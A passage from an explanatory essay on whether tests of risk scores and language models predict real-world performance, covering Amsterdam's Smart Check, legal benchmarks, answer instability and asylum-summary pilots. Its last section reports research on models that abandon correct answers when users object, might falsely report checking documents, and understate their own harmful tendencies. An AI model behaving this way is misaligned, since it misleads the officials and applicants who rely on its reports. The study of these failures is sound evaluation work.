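Decisions based on a score can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a score correctly puts a group's risk of reoffending at 40%, and the probation service gives half the group support that halves their risk. The service later finds that 30% reoffended, so the score looks ten points too high. If the service lowers the score and then withdraws the support because the group seems less risky, reoffending goes back up to 40%. Fraud flags can make a group look riskier than it is, because investigators find more mistakes where they look. When people are detained, no one can observe whether they would have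 reoffended if released.

| Cause | Does AUC reveal it? | Does calibration reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different population | Sometimes | If the formula is wrong for the new people |
| Different base rate | No | Yes |
| Variables recorded differently | If it changes the order of scores | Usually |
| Changed link between inputs and outcome | If it changes the order of scores | Usually |
| Software differs from the tested model | Only if measured on the software's own output | Only if measured on the software's own output |
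| Decisions alter the outcomes | Not reliably | Not reliably |

A score can look well calibrated on average if it overestimates risk for some groups and underestimates it for others, so an agency has to check calibration separately for groups such as people who have and have not been detained. All these checks also need outcomes from real cases, which take at least two years to collect if the score predicts reoffending within two years.

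### A fraud flag when fraud is rare

A change in the base rate does the most damage for the least visible reason. Take an invented fraud flag that catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. In a test file of 1,000 claims, 30% are fraudulent:

- The flag catches 240 of the 300 fraudulent claims.
- It wrongly flags 70 of the 700 honest ones.
- Of its 310 flags, 240 are right, or 77%.

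The agency then uses it on 1,000 ordinary claims, of which 2% are fraudulent:

- The flag catches 16 of the 20 fraudulent claims.
- It wrongly flags 98 of the 980 honest ones.
- Of its 114 flags, 16 are right, or 14%.

The flag treats fraudulent and honest claims exactly as it did in the test. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of fraud caught and *w* the share of honest people wrongly flagged:

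share of flags that are right = *cp* / [*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)]

AUC stays the same when the fraud rate changes. For a yes-or-no flag, it is the average of the share of fraud caught and the share of honest people left alone, so it is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 in both settings. The change can be detected by checking calibration, because fraud is present in only 14% of the cases where the form states a 77% chance of it.

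If only the base rate has changed, the percentage is easy to correct. The odds of fraud among all claims fall from 30:70 to 2:98, a factor of 21, so the odds behind each score need to be divided by 21. But investigators still open 98 honest people's files to find 16 fraudulent ones. For 77% of flags to be right again while catching as much fraud, the system could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 200.

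Believing the test result also changes how an investigator reads each file. If she expects three out of four flags to be right, she is likely to treat an unexplained deposit as confirmation of the flag. She would probably be more careful if she knew that six out of seven flags were wrong.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into this problem despite taking far more care than most authorities. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a classifier meant to take over from caseworkers the job of deciding which welfare applications investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay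 it back, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

The Dutch newspaper investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on the real data. It returned only totals because of data protection law. Their findings appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and in Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

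The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but excluded nationality, gender and age. The software flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Unlike OxRec's users, staff could see how each input contributed to a score.

Testing for bias meant choosing a definition of it. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the first model:

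| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged wrongly | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures and better on one. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. This difference in base rates makes conflicts between the measures unavoidable, as it did for COMPAS. The base rates are doubtful, however, because the city admitted that staff had labelled cases "investigation-worthy" partly by subjective interpretation.

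The city chose the third measure, so that each group would be equally burdened by needless investigations. In 2022 it ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

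To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The city did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. This nearly closed the nationality gap on the city's chosen measure. But the nationality gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the model's tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents, which the city had not checked.

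The corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. The city then claimed in *Researchworthiness*, the pilot's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose applications better than a member of staff. The entry also promised that one official would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide the application. Staff would receive training and instructions against automation bias.

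### What the live pilot showed

The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people for investigation than before, and its flags were about as likely to be justified as the caseworkers'. The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

The extra flags are the easier result to explain. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A threshold that suits the training cases is therefore far too low for actual applicants. Lighthouse Reports considers this a calibration problem that the city could easily have solved by raising the threshold. But a low threshold would not explain the reversed bias.

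Chance may account for some of the reversal, and the published accounts give no margin of error for the 22%. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and about 98 of the women, which is 22% more. A difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 22% more women, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

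Another possibility is that the officials judging the flags had changed their standards. An application counted as wrongly flagged if an official decided it did not merit investigation, and the pilot's bias was in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier bias. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a subjective label makes it hard to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the officials.

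The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it sounds. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, "no better than caseworkers" compares the model with caseworkers who handled different applications in an earlier period.

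Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have struggled to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. Some of the team wanted about 12 more months to refine it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte, on a system it had expected to save €2.4 million a year.

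In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so checking every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate. The low base rate also made the project technically harder.

Smart Check did not perform in its pilot as it had in testing. The pilot still served its purpose, because the city compared the results with its promises and stopped within months.

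### Scores that moved to another place

Some scores have transferred reasonably well. DeMichele, Baumgartner, Wenger and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Safety Assessment*, tested the PSA on more than 160,000 Kentucky cases from its first period of use there. Its AUC was about 0.65 for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and these outcomes became more common as scores rose. That result is modest but typical of pretrial scores. But the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, Wisconsin, so a good result in Kentucky evidently did not guarantee one there.

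*Absolute Recidivism Rates Predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R Sex Offender Risk Assessment Tools Vary Across Samples* (Helmus, Hanson, Thornton and colleagues, 2012) combined 23 samples. STATIC-99R, which Dutch probation officers also use, distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk men fairly consistently, but men with the same score reoffended at substantially different rates in different samples. A service can therefore use the tool's ranking with some confidence, for instance to decide who gets treatment first, but it needs local reoffending rates before it tells a judge that a man has a particular percentage risk.

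OxRec's formula fell between these cases. Local validation showed that it ranked people somewhat less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden and that its percentages needed recalibrating. Without that validation, Dutch defendants would have received percentages calibrated for Sweden.

### Scores that outlived their data

A score can fail even in the place where researchers built it if enough time passes. In *Cohort Bias in Predictive Risk Assessments of Future Criminal Justice System Involvement*, Montana, Nagin, Neil and colleagues (2023) followed children from several birth cohorts in Chicago. They trained models on an older cohort to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to younger cohorts. The models systematically overpredicted arrests in every racial group, whatever the inputs or type of model. A young person's risk of arrest depended partly on when they grew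 up, which a criminal record does not capture.

Bail reform can cause a similar error much faster. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson argue that many pretrial scores make "zombie predictions", because they rest on data from before the reforms that introduced them. Those reforms may include text-message reminders, help with transport and new kinds of supervision, all of which make people more likely to return to court. A score built on the old data then overstates the risk of releasing them, and judges may detain people because of risks that the reform has already reduced.

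Reminders can reduce missed court dates enough to make a validated risk score inaccurate. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, found that text messages cut missed court dates by 21% among people summoned for low-level offences in New York City. If the effect were the same for everyone in a bail court, a defendant with a stated risk of 30% would have an actual risk of about 24%. A court that treats 25% as high risk would then wrongly classify him as high risk. AUC would barely change, because it depends on how the score ranks defendants, and their order of risk would stay the same.

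Reform does not always lower risk, though. If a court starts releasing people it used to detain, missed court dates among released defendants may rise, as they did slightly in Kentucky after its 2011 law. Koepke and Robinson are right that the old data describe a system that no longer exists, but a court needs new data to measure the size and direction of the error. Until it has that data, it still has to use some estimate, and a judge's own sense of the risk comes from the same past cases.

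### The objection to predictive optimisation

Validation studies take for granted that an agency should be predicting people's behaviour at all. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues (2023) challenge this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use that term for decisions about individuals that rest on machine-learned predictions of their future. Agencies justify such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and the paper argues that seven recurring flaws undermine the justification on its own terms:

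- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The data rarely measure what officials really care about.
- The training data rarely match the setting where the agency uses the system.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Technical fixes cannot remove disparities between groups.
- People have little chance to contest the result.
- People change their behaviour in response to the system.

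Wang and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show why a particular system avoids these flaws before an agency uses it. They do not claim that every such system must fail.

Part of the case against relying on validated scores is strong. Scores use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and a judge cannot tell from a score for the risk of missing court whether a reminder would solve the problem. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) gives good support to the claim that life outcomes are hard to predict. In that study, 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict outcomes such as eviction and children's school grades. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple formula with four inputs.

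Smart Check had several of these flaws, but it is a borderline case of predictive optimisation. It estimated whether an application already contained a serious error, which an investigator could check, whereas nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. A model whose output can be checked can therefore be less accurate and still be useful, provided that the check is cheap and does little harm. Amsterdam's home visits are less likely to meet that condition than a phone call about a missing document would be.

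Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, doubted that it was legitimate to use data about past behaviour to judge people whose future behaviour is fundamentally unpredictable. He also warned that equalising errors between nationalities could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. Testing can reveal some of these disparities, but as the groups get smaller, they soon contain too few people to measure the differences.

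### Compared with whom?

The usual reply is that officials also make predictions, often badly, and that a score should replace their judgment if it predicts better. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why Smart Check had to meet a higher standard than the caseworkers, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, likewise thinks the aim has to be to improve on the existing procedure. He would weigh the good outcomes against the bad and compensate people the system misclassified.

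People predict reoffending about as well as algorithms in some experiments and worse in others. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that members of the public, given a few facts about a defendant, were about as accurate as COMPAS. But those participants were told after each case whether they had been right. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and also tested people without that feedback. The algorithms then did better, particularly when reoffending was rare and people had no way to learn how rare it was. Judges and probation officers seldom get such feedback, so the test without it is closer to their work. Dane County's judges nevertheless did better than the PSA would have done alone, which suggests that real officials can make up for the lack of feedback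 by using facts that the score leaves out.

The reply refutes the argument that an imperfect score must always be abandoned. But showing that a particular score is better than officials' judgement requires measuring how officials do on the same kind of cases, and few agencies have that measurement. The reply also assumes that officials' unaided predictions are the only alternative, but a court can send everyone a reminder without predicting who needs it. De Zwart wanted Amsterdam to look for people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. Anyone flagged by mistake would only receive an unnecessary letter.

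When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, describes plans to run random checks alongside those that staff start on suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. The city has also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

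## Whether test results predict a language model's accuracy on legal work

A risk score makes one kind of prediction, so researchers can validate it against recorded outcomes. A language model, however, may summarise an interview, look up a precedent and draft an order on the same day. Developers usually test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. LegalBench, a widely used legal benchmark, has 162 tasks, including one in which the model must classify evidence as hearsay or not from a short description.

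Courts and agencies also need a model to handle real files, which can run to dozens of pages with the decisive fact on only one of them. The parties may disagree about what happened. The answer has to reflect the law in force in the relevant place on the relevant date. Every authority cited has to exist and support the point. In 2025, two American judges withdrew rulings that did not meet this standard. Two people with the same case should also get the same answer.

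### What a legal benchmark measures

Construct validity is how far a test score is evidence about the thing the test is named after. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on a wide range of subjects. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results.

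Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success on it would not predict how well the model handles larger ones. Law exams probably have a similar weakness, because the examiner has already picked out the facts that matter and a candidate doesn't have to find them in, say, 50 pages of bank statements.

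One way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). LegalBench seems weak on discriminant validity, since *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that models' rankings on a public LegalBench leaderboard in July 2026 largely tracked their general capabilities.

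An agency may learn little from LegalBench's ranking of models that it could not learn from a general ranking. LegalBench may still be a good test, since a model that reads and reasons better may well do better legal work.

### Accuracy on questions of law

The best-known test of commercial legal research tools dates from 2024. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were then selling products that searched a legal database and had a language model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They found that the companies' tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

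These percentages describe products more than two years old and should not be used to estimate the error rate of current ones. The gap between the promise and the test results is still instructive. A vendor could keep a promise about citations while its customers received wrong answers, because a citation can lead to a real case that does not support the point.

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models often answered questions based on a false premise instead of correcting it. Someone without a lawyer is likely to ask such questions, for example how to appeal to a tribunal that has no power over their case. The models also could not always predict when they would hallucinate, and they were less accurate on local law than on US Supreme Court decisions. A benchmark that supplies the relevant rule in the question cannot detect any of these problems.

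Results in English may not hold for other languages either. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that models' results on legal tasks generally varied less from run to run in English than in other languages. A Dutch or Bulgarian court would therefore need a test in its own language.

### The same question asked twenty times

Unlike a rule engine, a language model may give different answers to the same facts. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They used a language model to condense each case into five paragraphs with changed names, giving the facts and the best arguments for each side. They then put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, using the settings that should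 make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

| Model (2024 versions) | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The cause is uncertain because the companies keep the details of their systems secret. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that small rounding differences between the computers that run a model may change its answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

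They define stability as the share of runs that give the more common answer. If stability is *s*, the chance that two people with identical cases get different answers is:

2*s*(1 − *s*)

A model that favours one party in 14 of 20 runs has a stability of 70%, so two people who each asked it the same question once would get different answers 42% of the time. Twenty runs can also miss rarer reversals. A model that gives the less common answer one time in 100 will look perfectly stable in about 82% of such tests.

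A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. In each pair, the model had weighed the arguments differently. A reviewer would struggle to notice this instability, because she normally sees only one answer and it reads well.

The problem is probably smaller in routine work than in the experiment, because the researchers chose cases on which experienced judges had disagreed. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable of the three models, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more than half the time.

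Newer models may answer more consistently. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, changed its answer on 14 of the 50 questions the researchers tried, and was probably more consistent than GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on 2026 models. An agency could cheaply test its own tool by running a few hundred closed cases through it several times each.

### The same question in different words

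Some American judges have asked language models what ordinary people mean by a word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models about the term and argued that they can be useful because they are trained on so much everyday writing.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that argument on 138 invented insurance disputes. More than 1,300 Americans had already given their views on whether the policies covered the losses. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. One wording ended "yes or no", another "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, only nine produced the same judgment in all nine wordings.

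That result overstates the problem, partly because some of the wordings confuse even people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument was about the value of training to predict text. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

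GPT-4 could still give a confident answer that few people agreed with. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought she was covered. At its best, with the cut-off between yes and no chosen to fit the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time.

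In an adversarial case, a lawyer could exploit a model's sensitivity to wording by trying different phrasings until it gives the answer her client needs, then showing the court only that result. An earlier test by the law professor Jonathan Choi suggests that she would have many phrasings to choose from. He used a model to paraphrase five interpretive questions in 2,000 ways each, and found that the answers of several models varied considerably with the wording.

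Choi also reports that answers from three 2025 models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points. *Generative Gap Filling* calculates that a typical individual's answer differs from that average by 21 to 23 points, so the models' answers were about as close to the average as a typical person's.

But a judge looking for ordinary meaning wants to know what people in general think. If one person's answer is off by about 22 points, the average answer of 30 randomly chosen people would be off by only about 22 / √30, or 4 points. A small survey would have been much more accurate than any of these models. Choi's figures measure distance from human opinion, so they don't show whether newer models are less sensitive to wording.

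### A case that judges had also decided

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o versions of a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, which was the opposite of the judges' pattern.

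It is hard to say whether GPT-4o or the judges did better. GPT-4o would rank above the judges on a benchmark that rewarded following precedent, but low on one that rewarded agreement with judges. Whoever designs the scoring has to decide what good judging is, and a court that relies on the score adopts that decision, perhaps without knowing it. Posner does not think AI will replace judges soon, according to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The experiment used one case and a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about how newer models would decide other cases.

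### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The study of debt cases in Los Angeles came much closer to real work, because Worledge and colleagues tested their assistant on the court's own files. These averaged about 55 pages, and some were scanned images. The software converts the pages to text and then, for each requirement, gives GPT-4.1 only the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A mistake can therefore arise before the model applies the law, for example if the software misreads a date on a scan. A benchmark that gives the model clean text would not detect such mistakes.

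The researchers sorted defects by their consequences:

- **Reject:** the debt is too old, no valid sworn declaration supports the claim, or the company has not shown that it owns the debt.
- **Reduce:** the company requests more than it originally claimed.
- **Amend:** the company could correct the fault by filing an amended complaint, for example where it has given no evidence of the debtor's address.

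Defects that the company could amend were the most common, affecting 32% of the judgments in the audit.

The assistant raised the law students' accuracy from 88.4% to 93.7%, and scored about 92.7% on its own. The assisted students caught 75 of the 89 defects. Someone who approved every requirement without opening a file would have caught none, but would still have scored 93.8% because defects were so rare.

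The same problem appears in the results for one requirement, proof of ownership. In six cases, the company suing could not prove it owned the debt. Students caught three of the six whether or not they used the assistant, so it gave debtors in such cases no more protection. The students' accuracy still rose from 88% to 93%, because the assistant cut the number of sound cases they wrongly rejected from about 22 to 11.

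Accuracy on single requirements also overstates accuracy on whole cases. The assistant alone was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all seven requirements right in about 59% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in messy files, but a clerk who hears "93% accurate" may not expect so many cases to contain a mistake.

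Some of the assistant's mistakes may have been disagreements about the right answer. Three trained law students checked each file, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. On whether the evidence supported the amount of the debt, two checkers agreed 92% of the time, while the assistant matched the majority 94% of the time.

The assistant saved reviewers about 13 seconds per requirement, or roughly a minute and a half per case. The savings were largest, around 30%, when reviewers had to search many pages for a fact such as the date of the last payment. They were smaller and not statistically significant for proof of ownership, which takes more reasoning.

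The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. Court staff might catch more errors because they know the work better, or fewer because they have less time for it. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should also show whether people check less carefully once they are used to the tool.

### Asylum summaries before and after the launch

The Home Office's pilot of asylum interview summaries used real claims and real caseworkers. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without. The reported time saving implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Staff recorded these times themselves. Caseworkers described the summary as a refresher on the claim.

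The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time because of this. The lack of references must also make errors harder to catch. A caseworker who doubts one sentence of a summary may have to search 50 pages for the answer it describes, whereas a clerk in Los Angeles can open the cited page.

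Specialists removed 9% of the summaries, but the ministry did not publish how many of those were inaccurate and how many were incomplete. The difference matters because a caseworker may notice a statement that contradicts the transcript, but she cannot tell from the summary alone that it leaves out an arrest.

The pilot provides little other evidence. The ministry reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so that percentage represents six caseworkers. None of the 11 people interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, although Green and Chen's experiment with risk scores suggested that people may not notice such an influence.

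After the tool went into operation in April 2026, the ministry's specialists checked a sample of 203 live summaries, and 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). If the sample was random, the failure rate for all live summaries was probably between about 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that investigated the tool for six months, also reports a higher error rate than in the pilot, and says that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

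This difference may mean that the tool's test performance did not carry over to use, but the two rates are not clearly comparable. The ministry has not published the form its specialists used to mark the summaries, so they may have failed some for smaller faults than those that led to removal in the pilot. The specialists may also have picked cases that looked doubtful. A real decline is also plausible, because the pilot covered only two units and the tool now handles a much wider range of claims.

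Nobody has published evidence of how caseworkers deal with faulty summaries. The minister told parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for the tool's suspension, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Both accounts can be true. A caseworker might read the whole transcript after the summary and still not notice what the summary left out, because she already has an idea from the summary of what the claim is about.

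The applicant is the person most likely to spot a mistake, because she knows what she said. She can correct the record of her interview, but the ministry does not tell her that it used AI or show her the summary.

The ministry says the tools only help trained caseworkers find their way through interview records and policy information. It says it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If those evaluations include the marking form and explain how the ministry chose its sample, they could settle whether the summaries really got worse.

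### Benchmark rank and work on real files

None of these studies compares models' benchmark ranks with their performance on real files. The Los Angeles researchers built their assistant on one model, so their results cannot show whether a higher-ranked model would have caught more defects. Alsherif and Deen say the asylum tool runs on GPT-4o. But Illingworth points out that no published government document names the model, so someone relying on official documents could not look up its rank.

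In the insurance disputes, larger models matched human opinion better than smaller ones, which is some indirect evidence that rank is informative. But models that rank close together on accuracy can differ greatly in other qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the appeal courts about equally often, yet GPT-4o changed its answer on four times as many questions. The rest of the software also matters, because a better model cannot make up for a page that the system never retrieved, and a caseworker can check a summary more easily if it has page references.

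Researchers could easily compare the two directly by running the Los Angeles assistant on the same files with five models that have different LegalBench scores, then checking whether the models rank in the same order. If rank on the benchmark had nothing to do with rank on the files, the two orders would match exactly one time in 120. With about 90 defects, a catch rate of 84% has a margin of error of around eight points, so the test would be too small to separate models with similar catch rates. It could still show whether a model near the top of the LegalBench ranking misses fewer defects than one near the bottom.

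Until someone does this, an agency can reasonably use rank to draw up a shortlist of models, but not to estimate how many faulty summaries its caseworkers will receive.

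## Whether a language model's behaviour is consistent across settings

An agency needs to know how a model tends to behave as well as how accurate it is. A model might recommend harsher outcomes for people who write in a certain dialect, drop a correct finding because a caseworker objects, or report checking a document it never opened. Researchers call such tendencies dispositions. Developers test for some of them before release, and an agency that relies on those tests assumes the model will behave the same way in its own offices.

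### Three kinds of consistency

That assumption can mean three things. The first is that a model's average behaviour stays the same across settings. The second is that the ranking of models stays the same, so that the least biased model in the test is also the least biased in use. The third is that results in one setting predict results in another, such as which kinds of case a model handles badly.

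Each of these can hold while another fails. In this invented example, two models recommend whether to grant housing and disability claims, which arrive in equal numbers. The percentages are rates of wrongful refusal.

| Setting | Model A: housing, disability (average) | Model B: housing, disability (average) | Change from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 2%, 6% (4%) | 3%, 7% (5%) | |
| Agency 1 | 6%, 18% (12%) | 9%, 21% (15%) | Averages triple |
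| Agency 2 | 3%, 7% (5%) | 2%, 6% (4%) | Ranking reverses |
| Agency 3 | 6%, 2% (4%) | 7%, 3% (5%) | Housing becomes the weak spot |

In Agency 1, the ranking still holds, and performance is still weakest on disability claims. In Agency 2, the averages move by only one point. In Agency 3, both the averages and the ranking are the same as in the test.

An agency deciding whether to use a model at all needs the average, while one choosing between two products needs only the ranking. A supervisor deciding which files her reviewers should read closely needs the forecast. If she relied on the test in Agency 3, her reviewers would read the wrong files closely.

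### The same choice within a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences depend on the task it is doing. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, first in answer to a bare question and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Some were subjective, such as which country has "cooler people", and others factual, such as life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of tasks, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons. Rewording the question had less effect than changing the task. When the researchers tried it with one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, the choices differed significantly in only 10% of comparisons.

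The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region or receiving a sum of money. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers also calculated how much of one outcome each model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes of five estimates makes the instability look larger than comparing two tasks, which typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

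In a smaller, exploratory test, nine models wrote texts that researchers scored for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking changed with the task on every trait, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points. As with Agency 2 in the table, the ranking is unreliable because the models are so alike, so it matters little which one an agency picks.

None of the tasks involved legal work, and opinions about countries differ greatly from official decisions. The researchers also could not tell whether a task changed what the model favours or only what it treated as suitable for the reader. The most useful finding for an agency is that the bare question often gave results further from the average than the other tasks did, so it was not a neutral baseline. A developer's test that uses only bare questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when drafting a refusal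 letter.

### Forecasting behaviour without the real cases

An agency that cannot test a model on its own cases could ask the model how it would behave, test it on invented cases, or look at how other models behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared these methods on nine evaluations, covering areas including bias, deference to the user, honesty and rule-breaking. They used 12 models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

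In the deference test, a model answers a question correctly and the user then objects. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned its correct answer in each of many subjects. A good forecasting method should identify the subjects where this happens most. The correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates would be 1 if the forecasts tracked the rates perfectly and 0 if they did not track them at all.

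| Forecasting method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Ask the model about itself, describing the situation | 0.04 |
| Ask the model about itself, showing it the test questions | 0.24 |
| Show it the questions but ask about AI systems in general | 0.28 |
| Test the model on invented scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| Use the average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. On evaluations where a high rate of the tested behaviour is harmful, models also estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below those of AI systems in general. A vendor gives an agency no useful evidence by passing on its model's claim that it treats everyone equally.

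The result for other models is less practical than it looks, because Blandfort and Pawar measured those models on the real test questions, whereas the invented scenarios only resembled those questions. An agency that could run other models on its own files could just as easily run the model it wants to buy. The method also worked unevenly, reaching 0.67 for deference but only 0.31 for demographic bias, so knowing where other models are biased is a weak guide to where a particular model is.

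Invented scenarios did much better in one of the nine evaluations, which covered harmful actions by models working autonomously. The correlation there was 0.56. So invented scenarios can be informative, but an agency would not know in advance whether its own were.

### Bias in tests close to official decisions

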